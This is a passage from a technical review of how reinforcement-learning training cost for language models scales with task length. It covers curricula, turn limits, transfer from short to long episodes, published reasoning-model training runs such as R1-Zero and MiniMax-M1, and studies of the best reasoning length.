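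A curriculum avoids this by training on chains of one step, then two, and so on, adding a step only when the newest one is reliable. If the goal is to complete 50-step chains half the time, each step has to succeed 98.6 percent of the time, because 0.986 to the fiftieth power is about one half. At every stage, all the earlier steps succeed together in at least half of episodes, and the new step starts at 80 percent, so at least 40 percent of episodes earn a reward.

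Towards the end of a stage, mistakes on the new step become the rare and informative events. They occur 1.4 percent of the time, so it takes about 730 episodes to collect ten of them. At 730 episodes per update, fifty stages of ten updates each would take about 365,000 episodes. Direct training would need almost twice as many for its first update.

The batch needed near the end of a stage grows in proportion to H, and so does the number of stages. If each stage takes a fixed number of updates, the number of episodes grows as H². If episodes also lengthen in proportion to the chain, the total text grows as H³, so doubling the final length produces eight times as much text. The curriculum reduces exponential growth to polynomial growth, but the exponent can still be well above 1. Motwani and colleagues derive the same batch sizes for training at full length with a separate reward for every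 correct step, because the model then learns the steps in order.

The proof assumes that each position in the chain has some parameters of its own, and that later stages don't erase what the model learned in earlier ones. If carrying a result forward takes much the same skill at step 5 as at step 50, a model could learn it once, and the training needed would rise less steeply with the length of the chain.

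The theory also explains only part of the experiment. It accounts for the failure of training on chains of five, where the success rate started at 3.6 percent, but not for why the even mix made the model worse at chains of two, since that mix contained plenty of short chains with frequent rewards. An even mix worked reasonably well in ScaleLogic, so the cause may be something particular to this run, such as its settings.

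The results don't show how much more training longer tasks need, because each stage had 200 training steps regardless of the accuracy it reached. In a further experiment, every stage ran until accuracy stopped improving. Models trained on more short chains and fewer long ones reached about the same final accuracy as a model trained on equal numbers of each length, but they processed more tokens in total. A developer with few long tasks can therefore compensate with more compute, at least when the imbalance is mild.

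### Raising the turn limit

Other experiments keep the tasks the same and change how many turns the agent may take. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B with limits between 10 and 80 turns. One set of tasks came from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps such as email and shopping, and the other from BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions.

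On AppWorld, a validation score based on the best of eight attempts rose from about 17 percent with a limit of 10 turns to about 60 percent with a limit of 30. It then stayed level up to 60 turns, while the cost of each training step kept rising. On BFCL, the score stayed level from 20 to 50 turns. In a separate BFCL comparison, a limit of 50 turns made training unstable and gave a lower average success rate than a limit of 15 (60.4 against 66.9 percent).

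*Long-MDR* (2026) describes a similar problem in training a research agent that works with images and text. With a fixed limit of 75 turns, the agent at first did about as well in validation as one with a limit of 25, then got worse with further training even though its training loss kept falling. Early in training, the extra turns mostly prolonged attempts that were already failing.

Zhang and colleagues therefore set the limit automatically. Their method takes the length that 90 percent of recent successful episodes stay within, adds ten turns, and gradually moves the limit towards the result. Whether it started at 10 or 50 turns, the limit settled within the range where the score had levelled off. On AppWorld, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a 50 percent success rate with 28 percent fewer tokens.

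These runs measure how allowing longer episodes affects training cost, separately from the cost of learning tasks that require them. The turn limit in a training log can overstate the horizon of the training, because a run with a limit of 60 turns may have taught skills that need only 30.

### Why the slopes differ

| Experiment | What gets longer | Effect on training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hilton and colleagues | Credit window, 1 to 256 actions | Slope rises from near 0 towards 1 |
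| Wang and colleagues, simplest logic | Proof depth, up to 96 | Slope of 1.44 in FLOP |
| Wang and colleagues, richest logic | Proof depth, up to 14 | Slope of 3.12 in FLOP |
| Motwani and colleagues, theory of direct training | Steps in a chain | Exponential |
| Motwani and colleagues, theory of a curriculum | Steps in a chain | Polynomial |
| Kim and colleagues | Actions required | Training becomes unstable |
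| Zhang and colleagues | Turns allowed, 10 to 80 | Cost per step rises, but score levels off |

Much of the disagreement is due to how often the model earns a reward at the start of training. In ScaleLogic, a model that guesses among four statements is right a quarter of the time at any depth, so rewards never become exponentially rare. This is probably why the amount of training needed followed a power law even when the model trained only on the deepest puzzles. Guessing rarely earns a reward on a chain of arithmetic problems, which ends in a number that is hard to guess, or on a Sudoku grid, which has to be right in every cell. In ScaleLogic, bad reasoning that ends in a guess still earns a reward a quarter of the time, but averaging over more episodes can remove that noise.

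The schedule changes the starting success rate at each length, and a curriculum alone lowered the ScaleLogic slope from 2.36 to 1.33. A reader who compares training runs by final episode length without knowing their schedules could mistake a better curriculum for a task that takes little compute to learn.

Feedback during the episode also lowers the slope. Hilton and colleagues gave a reward after every action, so their networks needed extra training only to overcome the noise from misplaced credit. Subgoals have a similar effect for an agent, and bundling actions reduces the number of decisions that share one final reward. More generally, Zhang points out that the variance of the update in long episodes depends on how the effects of different actions are correlated, on the baseline and on which episodes the model produces, so no single multiplier for length can apply everywhere.

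The language-model experiments with one final reward and no curriculum suggest that the slope is above 1 or that training fails outright. Cotra's formula comes closest to the results on the simplest ScaleLogic puzzles, but even on those the number of episodes grew in proportion to depth.

### From small models to frontier training

The language models in these experiments had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and their episodes were short. ScaleLogic capped answers at 8,192 tokens, while the agent episodes in Zhang's survey run to 100,000 tokens or more. The data don't support extending the steepest ScaleLogic slope from a depth of 14 to 1,400, which would multiply the compute by about 1.7 million.

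Frontier models also start from much higher success rates. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes a 100-step chain about twice in ten billion attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time completes it in about 90 percent of attempts. Both rates follow p^H, but the second model still earns rewards often at that length, and they would become scarce only on tasks of several thousand steps. An experiment with a weak model can therefore find a steep slope at lengths where the same experiment with a strong model would find almost none.

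The tasks leave out recovery from mistakes. In a chain of arithmetic problems, an early error that goes unnoticed ruins the final answer, and nothing in the problem reveals it. A coding agent that makes a bad edit may see a test fail and fix the edit, so the chance of success need not fall as p^H. Real long tasks also have difficulties that these puzzles lack, such as unclear goals, tests that miss errors and a limited supply of training tasks. ScaleLogic, by contrast, can generate as many new puzzles as a run needs, and its model saw each one only once.

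## Experiments on transfer from short training episodes to longer tasks

If what a model learns in short episodes transferred fully to longer tasks, developers wouldn't have to train on long episodes, and even partial transfer would save a lot of compute. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and full attention, one episode of a million tokens takes as much compute as about 850 episodes of 10,000 tokens. In a run of a million short episodes and 1,000 long ones, the long ones would use nearly half the compute. If 100 long episodes were enough, they would use only 8 percent.

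Transfer can lower training cost at every task length without changing how steeply cost rises with length. If training at any length prepares a model for tasks three times as long, a developer can train at a third of the target length, which at a slope of 1.7 costs about a sixth as much. But a task ten times as long still needs training episodes ten times as long, so the slope is unchanged. The slope would fall to zero only if the same short episodes prepared the model for tasks of any length.

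Researchers have tested three kinds of transfer. The first is thinking about one problem for longer than in training. The second is completing more steps of a familiar kind, such as eight linked mathematics problems after training on pairs. The third is handling a task with a new structure, such as a project in which early decisions limit later ones.

### Thinking longer about one problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning discourages a model from thinking past the length limit used in training. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an answer earns a reward only if it ends within that limit, so the model learns to finish by then even when it is later given more room. If it does continue, it faces a situation it never encountered in training, and its reasoning often becomes repetitive.

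*e3* (2025) proposed teaching models to explore so that they can use more thinking time than they had in training. According to Wu and colleagues, methods that encourage exploration through the choice of training problems and a curriculum help only up to about three or four times the training length. Accuracy on the ScaleLogic puzzles fell to chance at a similar ratio, about three times the training depth.

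Wu and colleagues got much further by changing how the model generates its answer. Their method is a loop:

1. The model reasons about the problem, up to a fixed number of tokens.
2. It writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, covering what it tried and what it concluded.
3. The software deletes the reasoning and keeps the summary.
4. The model reads the problem and the summary and starts reasoning again. Its next summary combines the new reasoning with the old summary.

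In one example, the task is to find a set of square numbers that together use each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once and have the smallest possible sum. In the first round the model finds 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784, and the summary lists them as the only valid set so far. The model begins the second round by checking that set.

The loop can run for any number of rounds, and each round stays within the length the model trained on. The method relies on the model being able to improve a summarized attempt more easily than it can solve the problem from scratch. In training, Wu and colleagues store summaries and reuse them as starting points, so the model can practise the later rounds of a long chain without generating the whole chain each time.

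They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way with a budget of 16,000 tokens. On problems from the November 2025 HMMT, a mathematics tournament for secondary-school students, its accuracy rose from 40 percent with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70 percent with 512,000. On another problem set, IMO-AnswerBench, its accuracy rose from 41 percent to 58 percent with 256,000 tokens, which was higher than that of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that generated its answers in the ordinary way. The small model also improved on science questions, although it was trained only on mathematics.

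Training on full 512,000-token episodes would have taken 32 times as many tokens per episode, and more than 32 times the compute with full attention. Some of the improvement comes from the loop, because the original model does better with it even before training, though it doesn't reach as high a score. The method also moves much of the compute from training to use, since the model has to generate half a million tokens per problem to reach the top score.

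Mathematics problems suit this method because the model sees the full question in every round and can rederive a lost intermediate result. An agent may be unable to recover a detail that its summary left out. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter model with five ways of managing a full context. On a test of recall, agents that could search a complete log of their history scored 95 to 97 percent, while those whose methods discarded information scored at most 21 percent. In research sessions with several questions, the searchable log beat one summary-based method by only 8.8 points. Summaries work much better when the agent needs its conclusions than when it needs exact details.

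### Completing more steps of a familiar kind

*R-HORIZON* (2025) tests whether models that solve single problems can also solve several in a row. It links existing problems much as *h1* did, and the model has to get every answer right to score. The fourth column below gives the success rate to expect if errors were independent, calculated from the average single-problem rate:

| Model | Linked problems | Single problem | Linked, if errors were independent | Linked, measured |
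|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 from AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 5 from AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 5 from AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 72% | 69.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 16 from MATH500 | 93.6% | 35% | 0% |

The large Qwen model did almost as well as expected on the 2024 problems and far worse than expected on the 2025 ones, although it solves single problems from both years about equally often. Most errors came from the reasoning within individual problems, which got worse as the number of problems grew, and relatively few came from carrying answers forward. Models often stopped after answering only some of the problems, and when they checked their work, they tended to check only the current problem.

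The limit on answer length may account for part of the drop. *R-HORIZON* allowed 64,000 tokens, a limit intended to be ample. But versions of DeepSeek-R1 have used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per AIME problem. At that rate, five problems would take 60,000 to 115,000 tokens.

The same work then used GRPO to train R1-Qwen-7B, a small model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, on either single or linked problems. The scores below are averages over four problem sets. The linked tests used chains of eight problems for MATH500 and pairs for the other three sets.

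| Training problems | Single-problem score | Linked score |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 66.4 | 20.1 |
| Single | 74.3 | 21.3 |
| Linked pairs | 76.1 | 36.5 |
| Chains of four | 73.7 | 43.2 |
| Mix of one to four | 72.8 | 43.1 |

Training on single problems improved accuracy on those but hardly helped with linked problems, much as in the *h1* experiments on school arithmetic. On AIME 2024, accuracy on single problems rose from 48.3 to 57.9 percent. Accuracy on linked pairs would have risen from about 23 to 34 percent if errors were independent, but it rose only from 16.4 to 16.7 percent. Training on pairs raised accuracy on pairs to 34.1 percent.

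Training on short chains of problems partly transferred to longer ones. On chains of eight MATH500 problems, accuracy was 11.8 percent before training, 8.4 percent after training on single problems, 21.4 percent after training on pairs and 50.6 percent after training on chains of four. Training on pairs seems to develop some ability to link problems that training on single problems does not, and training on longer chains seems to develop it further.

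#### When the steps are easy but the state is cluttered

A longer task also gives the model more to look at when it chooses each step. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) separates this effect from the difficulty of the steps themselves. Its agents process tables in workflows of 4, 8 or 16 operations, calling tools that sort, filter or transform the tables. At each step, the agent sees the existing tables and two possible tool calls, and must pick the one that comes next.

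Nie and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model the correct action at every step. They trained an adapter for Qwen3-1.7B on four-step workflows and tested it on 20 new workflows of each length:

| Training and view of the tables | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 4 steps, all contents shown | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Trained on 4 steps, only the next step's inputs shown | not given | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
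| Trained on the tested length, all contents shown | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The adapter trained on four steps failed every 16-step workflow when the screen showed all the tables. In the later steps, it chose correctly about half the time, no better than guessing between two options. When the other tables' contents were hidden, it chose correctly 98 percent of the time. It had therefore learned how to choose an action, but couldn't apply this when the screen held more tables than it had seen in training.

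Hiding the other tables also shows the model which inputs matter, so the compact view is partly a hint. An explicit hint with all the tables visible improved the adapter's performance, but not to the level it reached with the compact view. A separate test showed a risk of training on the compact view. Three models trained that way on 16-step workflows each completed all 50 new workflows with the same view, but none when every table was visible.

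Without any training on these workflows, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 16 of 20 at 16 steps with everything visible, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model completed none.

The results also bear on Cotra's argument that frequent feedback shortens the effective horizon. Each training set for the small model had 800 labelled actions, from either 200 four-step workflows or 50 sixteen-step ones. Training on the long workflows therefore took about as many labelled actions as training on the short ones to reach nearly the same reliability, though each prompt was longer. The experiment leaves out exploration and credit assignment, which would add to the cost of training with one final reward.

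#### How much of a long demonstration to use

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, asked how much of a long demonstration is worth training on. Their training was also supervised. Qwen3-8B learned to imitate a stronger model working at the command line, from demonstrations cut off after a set number of tokens. They then ran each trained model eight times on every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

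| Tokens kept | Training time | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts | Successes after recovering from an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 hours | 24 | 78 | 61 |
| 8,000 | 22 hours | 25 | 97 | 72 |
| 12,000 | 35 hours | 29 | 111 | 82 |
| 16,000 | 51 hours | 26 | 110 | 83 |

Even models trained on the shortest excerpts of the demonstrations could solve 24 tasks. Longer excerpts mainly made models more reliable, because recovery from failed commands tends to come late in a demonstration and short excerpts leave it out. Models trained on the shortest excerpts tended to give up too early.

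Going from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens increased training time by 43 percent but did not increase the number of successes. The model's successful runs also got longer, from an average of 10.8 turns to 12.7, which Dang and colleagues interpret as needless persistence. The reported margins of error account for variation between repeated tests but not between repeated training runs, so the drop from 29 to 26 tasks could partly be chance.

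Training first on short excerpts and then on selected later portions, those to which the partly trained model already assigned the highest probability, gave better results. At 16,000 tokens, this raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126. With only half of the long data, the model succeeded 122 times and training took 23 percent less time. At least for imitation learning, a limited amount of well-chosen long data therefore worked better than all of it.

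For robots, longer reinforcement learning episodes helped mostly after the first task. *CRONOS* (2026) compared training on ordinary short episodes (length setting 80) with training that continues through successive tasks (length setting 320), then tested the robots on four tasks in a row without stopping. Both kinds of training gave similar results on the first task. On the second, the longer training raised success from 26 to 40 percent for one model and from 18 to 33 percent for another. By the fourth task, it had nearly doubled the first model's success rate and tripled the second's.

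### Managing a task with a new structure

Long projects often consist of parts that a model can do separately. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) describes 32 everyday projects in a simulated world of 70 web applications. Later stages depend on earlier decisions and files, and a project can take thousands of steps. The strongest model completed 31.5 percent of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5 percent with a fuller one, and no model finished a whole project. Models did substantially better when they attempted some of the same subtasks separately, under the same scoring rules.

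That comparison is more informative than a low score on a long task. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) presents 69 programming tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests that build on the agent's own earlier code. The best of nine frontier models solved 18.5 percent of them. A model that succeeded on each request about 84 percent of the time, with independent errors, would also complete about 18.5 percent of ten-request chains. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the model lacks a skill specific to long projects or just makes ordinary mistakes often enough to fail most chains.

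Agents may also get worse when they do unrelated tasks one after another in the same session. Romain Froger and colleagues tested this in *No Reset: Evaluating and Training Persistent Agents on Task Sequences*, as Voss (2026) reports in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*. They turned two existing benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and GAIA2, into sequences in which the conversation, files and earlier mistakes carry over from task to task. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of software tasks, and in GAIA2 an assistant works across email, calendars and shopping while new messages arrive (*Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, 2026).

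Agents that did well on single tasks became less reliable as the session went on. Froger and colleagues then trained agents by reinforcement learning on whole sequences, which made them more reliable and helped on types of tasks they hadn't trained on. Voss gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so they can't be weighed against the cost of the longer episodes.

Earlier work can help or hurt an agent later in a session. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, reset the agent's working environment once partway through. This helped in sessions that had been going badly and hurt in those that had been going well. Some of this would happen by chance, because sessions selected for low scores tend to do better on any second try. The agents also took 4.3 fewer steps per request late in a session than early on. They relied more on what they had already built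 and probably missed more of its errors.

#### Transfer to other subjects

Several projects trained agents on one type of work and tested them on another. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning only on software tasks and reports that its skills carried over to command-line work, web research and using websites. In the other direction, Surge AI, which sells training data, found that training a model on tasks without any coding raised its score on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro by 5.8 points.

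The benefit seems to be much smaller across environments than within one. According to a summary of *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, training a 7-billion-parameter model on easy tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop, raised its score on hard ones by 60.1 points. In environments the model hadn't trained on, the average gain was only 3 to 4 points. Training in BabyAI, which lists the valid actions at every step, lowered the model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. *R-HORIZON* likewise found that many reasoning models could no longer call tools properly in web searches. Easy tasks aren't always short, so the large gain within WebShop is only indirect evidence about length.

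Liu (2026), in *AREX-2*, used long training episodes instead of short ones, in subjects where solutions are easy to check. The training data showed an agent repeatedly improving its solutions to machine-learning and programming problems. The resulting 27-billion-parameter agent also did well at web research, scoring 84.0 on the BrowseComp benchmark, and kept improving when it had more rounds to work. If persistence carries over to other subjects like this, developers may need to pay for long episodes in only a few subjects, though those episodes would be no shorter.

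### When short training is enough

Training on short episodes has transferred furthest when each step of the longer task resembles a step from training. A model using Reasoning Cache receives a problem and a short summary whether it is in its second round or its thirtieth. The small table-processing model could handle 16 steps once the researchers hid the tables it didn't need. Developers can sometimes create this similarity through the harness, for example by compacting the context, but then the agent needs a way to recover details that the summary leaves out.

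Including linked steps in training also helps. The *R-HORIZON* results suggest that training on two linked problems helps far more than training on two separate ones. Kim and colleagues trained agents on shorter tasks that still involved sequences of dependent actions, and these agents could often complete longer tasks. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model's success at 16 steps suggests that stronger starting models may need less of this practice.

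Training cost can therefore stay almost flat as a model thinks longer about one problem, since training at 16,000 tokens remained useful up to 512,000 tokens. When a task has more steps of a familiar kind, training on short chains helps with chains a few times as long, which lowers the cost but may not change how fast it grows with chain length. Lengthening the training chains from two problems to four more than doubled accuracy on chains of eight, so a developer who needs reliable long chains still has a reason to pay for longer episodes. The case for training only on short episodes is weakest for tasks with a new structure, since even frontier models do worse on the same subtasks when these are part of a whole project.

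## Published training runs of reasoning models

Most of the controlled experiments on length and transfer used models small enough to train many times. Developers of the largest models can afford few such comparisons, and they usually publish the record of one successful run. These records show roughly how many episodes full-scale training takes and what they cost.

Four developers published records of this kind in 2025, and DeepSeek's is the fullest. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version of the R1 report published in *Nature*, gives the training settings for R1-Zero, and its supplement gives the model's training cost. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a model with linear attention in seven of every eight layers. *Magistral* (2025) describes the French company Mistral's first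 reasoning model, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

| | R1-Zero | MiniMax-M1 | Magistral Medium | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit (tokens) | 32,768, later 65,536 | 40,000, raised in stages to 80,000 | 16,000, then 24,000, then 32,000 before a penalty begins | – |
| Mean length late in the run | About 9,000 at step 8,000 | Over 20,000 on test questions | – | – |
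| Distinct tasks | 80,000 to 208,000 | About 160,000 | 73,000 | 3,995 |
| Steps | 10,400 | – | – | 170 |
| Episodes | 5.3 million | – | – | – |
| GPU-hours | 101,000 | About 258,000 | – | – |
| Rental cost | $202,000 | $534,700 | – | – |
| AIME 2024 score | 15.6% to 77.9% | 68% to 80% | 26.8% to 73.6% | 70.1% to 85.1% |

Dashes mark gaps. The GPU-hours for MiniMax-M1 follow from its use of 512 H800 chips for three weeks.

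The number of steps is a poor measure of the amount of training, because each developer chooses how many episodes go into a step. R1-Zero used 512. Mistral started with about 8,000 and cut this to 2,000 as answers grew longer. Qwen3 trained for 170 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. The Qwen team says only that a large batch and many attempts per question helped, but at 8,000 episodes per step, Qwen3's run would total 1.4 million episodes, about a quarter of R1-Zero's.

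The two runs also started from different kinds of model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model that had not been deliberately trained on long reasoning. MiniMax first trained its model on another 7.5 trillion tokens of text, 70 percent of it science, code, books and reasoning, and then on worked examples with long chains of thought. The model has 45.9 billion active parameters, so training on the extra text alone took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MiniMax's $534,700 figure covers only the reinforcement learning that followed.

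### R1-Zero's episodes and compute

Each of R1-Zero's 10,400 steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each:

10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5,324,800 episodes

Guo and colleagues describe this as 1.6 passes through the training set, which implies about 208,000 questions. The supplement lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions, which would mean a little over four passes. The model attempted each question about 26 times if the training set had 208,000 questions, or about 67 times if it had 80,000.

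The number of tokens has to be estimated. If answers grew steadily over the first 8,000 steps, they averaged 4,750 tokens. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the length limit, and both length and accuracy jumped. This estimate assumes that answers averaged 10,000 to 20,000 tokens after that point.

| Steps | Episodes | Mean length | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8,200 | 4.2 million | 4,750 | 20 billion |
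| 8,201 to 10,400 | 1.1 million | 10,000 to 20,000 | 11 to 23 billion |
| Whole run | 5.3 million | 5,900 to 8,000 | 31 to 42 billion |

On these figures, the last fifth of the steps produced between a third and a half of all the text.

DeepSeek's model has 37 billion active parameters (N). R1-Zero's training compared the model with an older copy of itself to keep it from drifting too fast, which raised compute from the usual 8N FLOP per token to 10N. Excluding attention, the run used about 1.2 to 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, at 6N FLOP per token, used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By this count, reinforcement learning used about 0.4 percent as much compute.

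R1-Zero's run used a much larger share of chip time than of operations, relative to pretraining. Its estimated operations, spread over 101,000 GPU-hours, come to 3 to 4 percent of an H800's peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At a third of peak, a typical rate, pretraining would have taken about 2.7 million GPU-hours, and R1-Zero's run used nearly 4 percent as many. That is about ten times its share of operations, which fits the earlier point that generating text one token at a time leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

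Each episode took about 69 seconds of GPU time, which cost about 4 cents at $2 per GPU-hour. Each round of generation supplied 16 updates, so the run consisted of 650 rounds of about 18 minutes. At 50 tokens per second, an answer that reached the original length limit would have taken 11 of the 18 minutes to generate. To shorten the wait for the longest answers, DeepSeek had the model draft several tokens ahead and then check them together.

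For a model with 37 billion parameters, Cotra's formula gives about 480 billion samples, about 90,000 times the 5.3 million episodes R1-Zero used. When training needs so few episodes, a developer can make them longer. If R1-Zero had needed the same number of episodes at 100,000 tokens each, its reinforcement learning would have used about 6 percent as much compute as pretraining, again excluding attention, and at a million tokens each, about 60 percent.

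The same amount of training produces much lower scores when the starting model is weaker. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B with the same batch size for more than 10,000 steps, and the model reached 47.0 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9 percent for R1-Zero. An older 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 22.3 percent after about 10,000 steps.

### Why answers get longer

Answers have lengthened across model generations as well as within single training runs. Epoch AI finds that responses to benchmark questions are getting longer over time, most of all in reasoning models. On 366 problems from 2024 mathematics contests, GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens on average and solved 24.7 percent, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8 percent.

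R1-Zero's reward does not favour length, but it favours habits that make a correct answer more likely, and some of those habits take more tokens. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem and checks its work in four of them. Two of those four succeed, as do three of the other twelve. The group average is 5/16, or about 0.31. The attempts with checking average 0.5, which is 0.19 above the group average, and the others average 0.25, which is 0.06 below it. The update therefore makes checking more common, and answers get longer as a side effect.

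R1-Zero's training record fits this account. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. The finished R1 also writes more on harder problems, using fewer than 7,000 tokens on easy contest problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. A 32-billion-parameter model in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) began at about 500 tokens, as R1-Zero did, and also wrote more as training went on.

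Developers also lengthen episodes deliberately. Mistral designed its training stages so that answers would keep getting longer, raising the length limit and adding harder problems whenever the model was ready. Longer answers used more chip memory, so Mistral reduced its batch size. In its tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, batch size hardly affected how much the model improved after a given number of problems, as long as each batch had more than about 1,000 answers and was used for a single update.

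Some of the increase in length comes from the algorithm, not from better reasoning. The original GRPO gives each token in a long answer less weight than one in a short answer, so it penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. PPO can have the opposite effect. As commonly set up, it applies a small penalty at every token for departing from the original model, so longer answers accumulate more penalty, which the DeepSeek team suggests may limit length. Neural reward models add another bias. MiniMax found that the ones it used for open-ended questions gave higher scores to longer answers regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Correcting this before training often failed, so MiniMax had to monitor for the problem during the run and recalibrate the reward model when it appeared.

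MiniMax also found that wrong answers lengthened much faster than right ones and reached the length limit first, so the text near the limit came mostly from wrong answers. With few right answers to offset them, training lowered the probability of nearly all the text there, and the ends of long answers became garbled. The company changed how it averaged the loss, limited the size of updates more tightly, and stopped any answer in which 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was repeating itself. It raised the limit by 8,000 tokens at a time, and only when the longest 1 percent of answers were approaching it and the text had become stable.

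### Whether the added length causes the gain

In every run with a published length curve, accuracy and length rose together. Longer reasoning may have produced the gain, or training may have improved the model in some other way while making it wordier.

The jump at step 8,200 of R1-Zero's run is the closest thing in these records to an experiment, because DeepSeek raised the length limit at a known step. The average answer was then far shorter than the old limit of 32,768 tokens, so that limit can only have affected the longest answers, presumably those to the hardest problems. R1-Zero also had the most room to improve on those problems. On the MATH dataset, it soon solved 90 to 95 percent of problems in the three easier levels, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55 to 90 percent over the whole run.

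MiniMax released its model both at the 40,000-token stage and after the extension to 80,000, which gives another before-and-after comparison:

| Test | 40,000-token version | 80,000-token version |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 62.3% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55.6% | 56.0% |
| TAU-bench, retail (customer service with tools) | 67.8% | 63.5% |

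With the length limit doubled, scores rose by two or three points in mathematics and competitive programming, barely changed in software repair, and fell on one test of tool use. The gains can't be attributed to length alone, because the later version had also trained for longer and on harder problems.

Mistral treats length as the main resource behind its model's improvement. Its researchers took the saved versions of a 24-billion-parameter model from one training run, found the two directions in which the weights had moved most, and shifted the final weights by various amounts along them. They measured the reward and average length of each altered model's answers. Between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens, reward rose with the logarithm of length, so each doubling of length came with about the same gain. If the added length produces the gain, each further gain of the same size takes twice as many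 tokens as the one before. But shifting the weights may have changed the quality of the reasoning as well as its length, so the curve doesn't separate their effects.

In another experiment, Mistral rewarded programs for the fraction of tests they passed, instead of all or nothing. This cut the amount of data discarded because every answer in a group received the same reward to a third, which should have made each episode more informative. After 250 steps, though, the model scored 2 percent lower on LiveCodeBench than with all-or-nothing rewards, and its answers had grown more slowly. Mistral suspects that partial credit also rewarded wrong solutions, which would explain the lower score even if answer length played no role.

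Extra tokens improve accuracy little if the model doesn't build on them. A majority vote among 16 separate GPT-4o answers hardly improved its score on the 2024 contest problems, even though those answers together contain more text than one answer from R1. On AIME 2024, a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. R1 gains from long answers because they let it return to its earlier mistakes.

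There is also evidence against length as the cause of higher accuracy. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones across many models, and that reinforcement learning often shortens answers early in training without loss of accuracy. The first finding is weak evidence by itself, because hard problems lead to both long answers and errors. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) avoids this problem by sampling ten answers to each question and ranking them by length, so that every rank covers the same questions. For a small model trained on R1's outputs, accuracy first rose with length and then fell. *Critical Thinking* (2025) finds that the best length varies with the model and task, and is higher for models trained by reinforcement learning. The gains may therefore come from training that teaches a model to use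 more tokens well, not from the extra tokens alone.

#### The best length for a trained model

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, a study presented at the ICML conference, tested this during training. They trained copies of the same model on the same problems for the same number of steps, and varied only how strongly the reward or the weighting of answers favoured brevity. One of their methods uses this reward:

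reward = correctness − β × length × max(success rate, 1/G)

Correctness is 1 or 0, the success rate is the share of the model's attempts at that problem that were right, and G is the number of attempts. The penalty is greatest on problems with a high success rate. Setting β to zero removes the penalty, and raising it produces models with progressively shorter answers.

In many of the comparisons, accuracy rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best copy of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7 percent with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the copy with no penalty scored 19.5 percent with answers of over 12,000. A 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern in mathematics and programming. Qwen3-1.7B was a partial exception, since its copy without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best of the others.

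Nohara and colleagues then looked at the most common answer to each problem across many samples. Its accuracy kept rising with length even where the accuracy of single samples fell. To see how both can happen, suppose a model answers each of two problems ten times. With short answers, it gets the first problem right nine times and the second three times, and six of its wrong answers to the second agree. It is right 60 percent of the time, but its most common answer is right only on the first problem. With long answers, it gets the first right six times and the second five times, and its errors are scattered. It is right only 55 percent of the time, but its most common answer is right on both problems.

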